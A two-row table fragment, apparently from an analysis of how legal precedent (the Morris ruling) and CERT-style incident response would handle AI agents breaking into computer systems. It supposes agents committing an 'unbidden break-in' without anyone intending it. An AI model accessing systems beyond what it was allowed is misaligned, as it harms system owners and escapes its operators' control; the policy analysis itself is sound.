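| The Morris ruling | Holds for deliberate release, probably fails for an unbidden break-in | The ruling still requires intentional access |
| CERT | Good model for response, poor model for investigation | The company that runs the agents holds most of the evidence |
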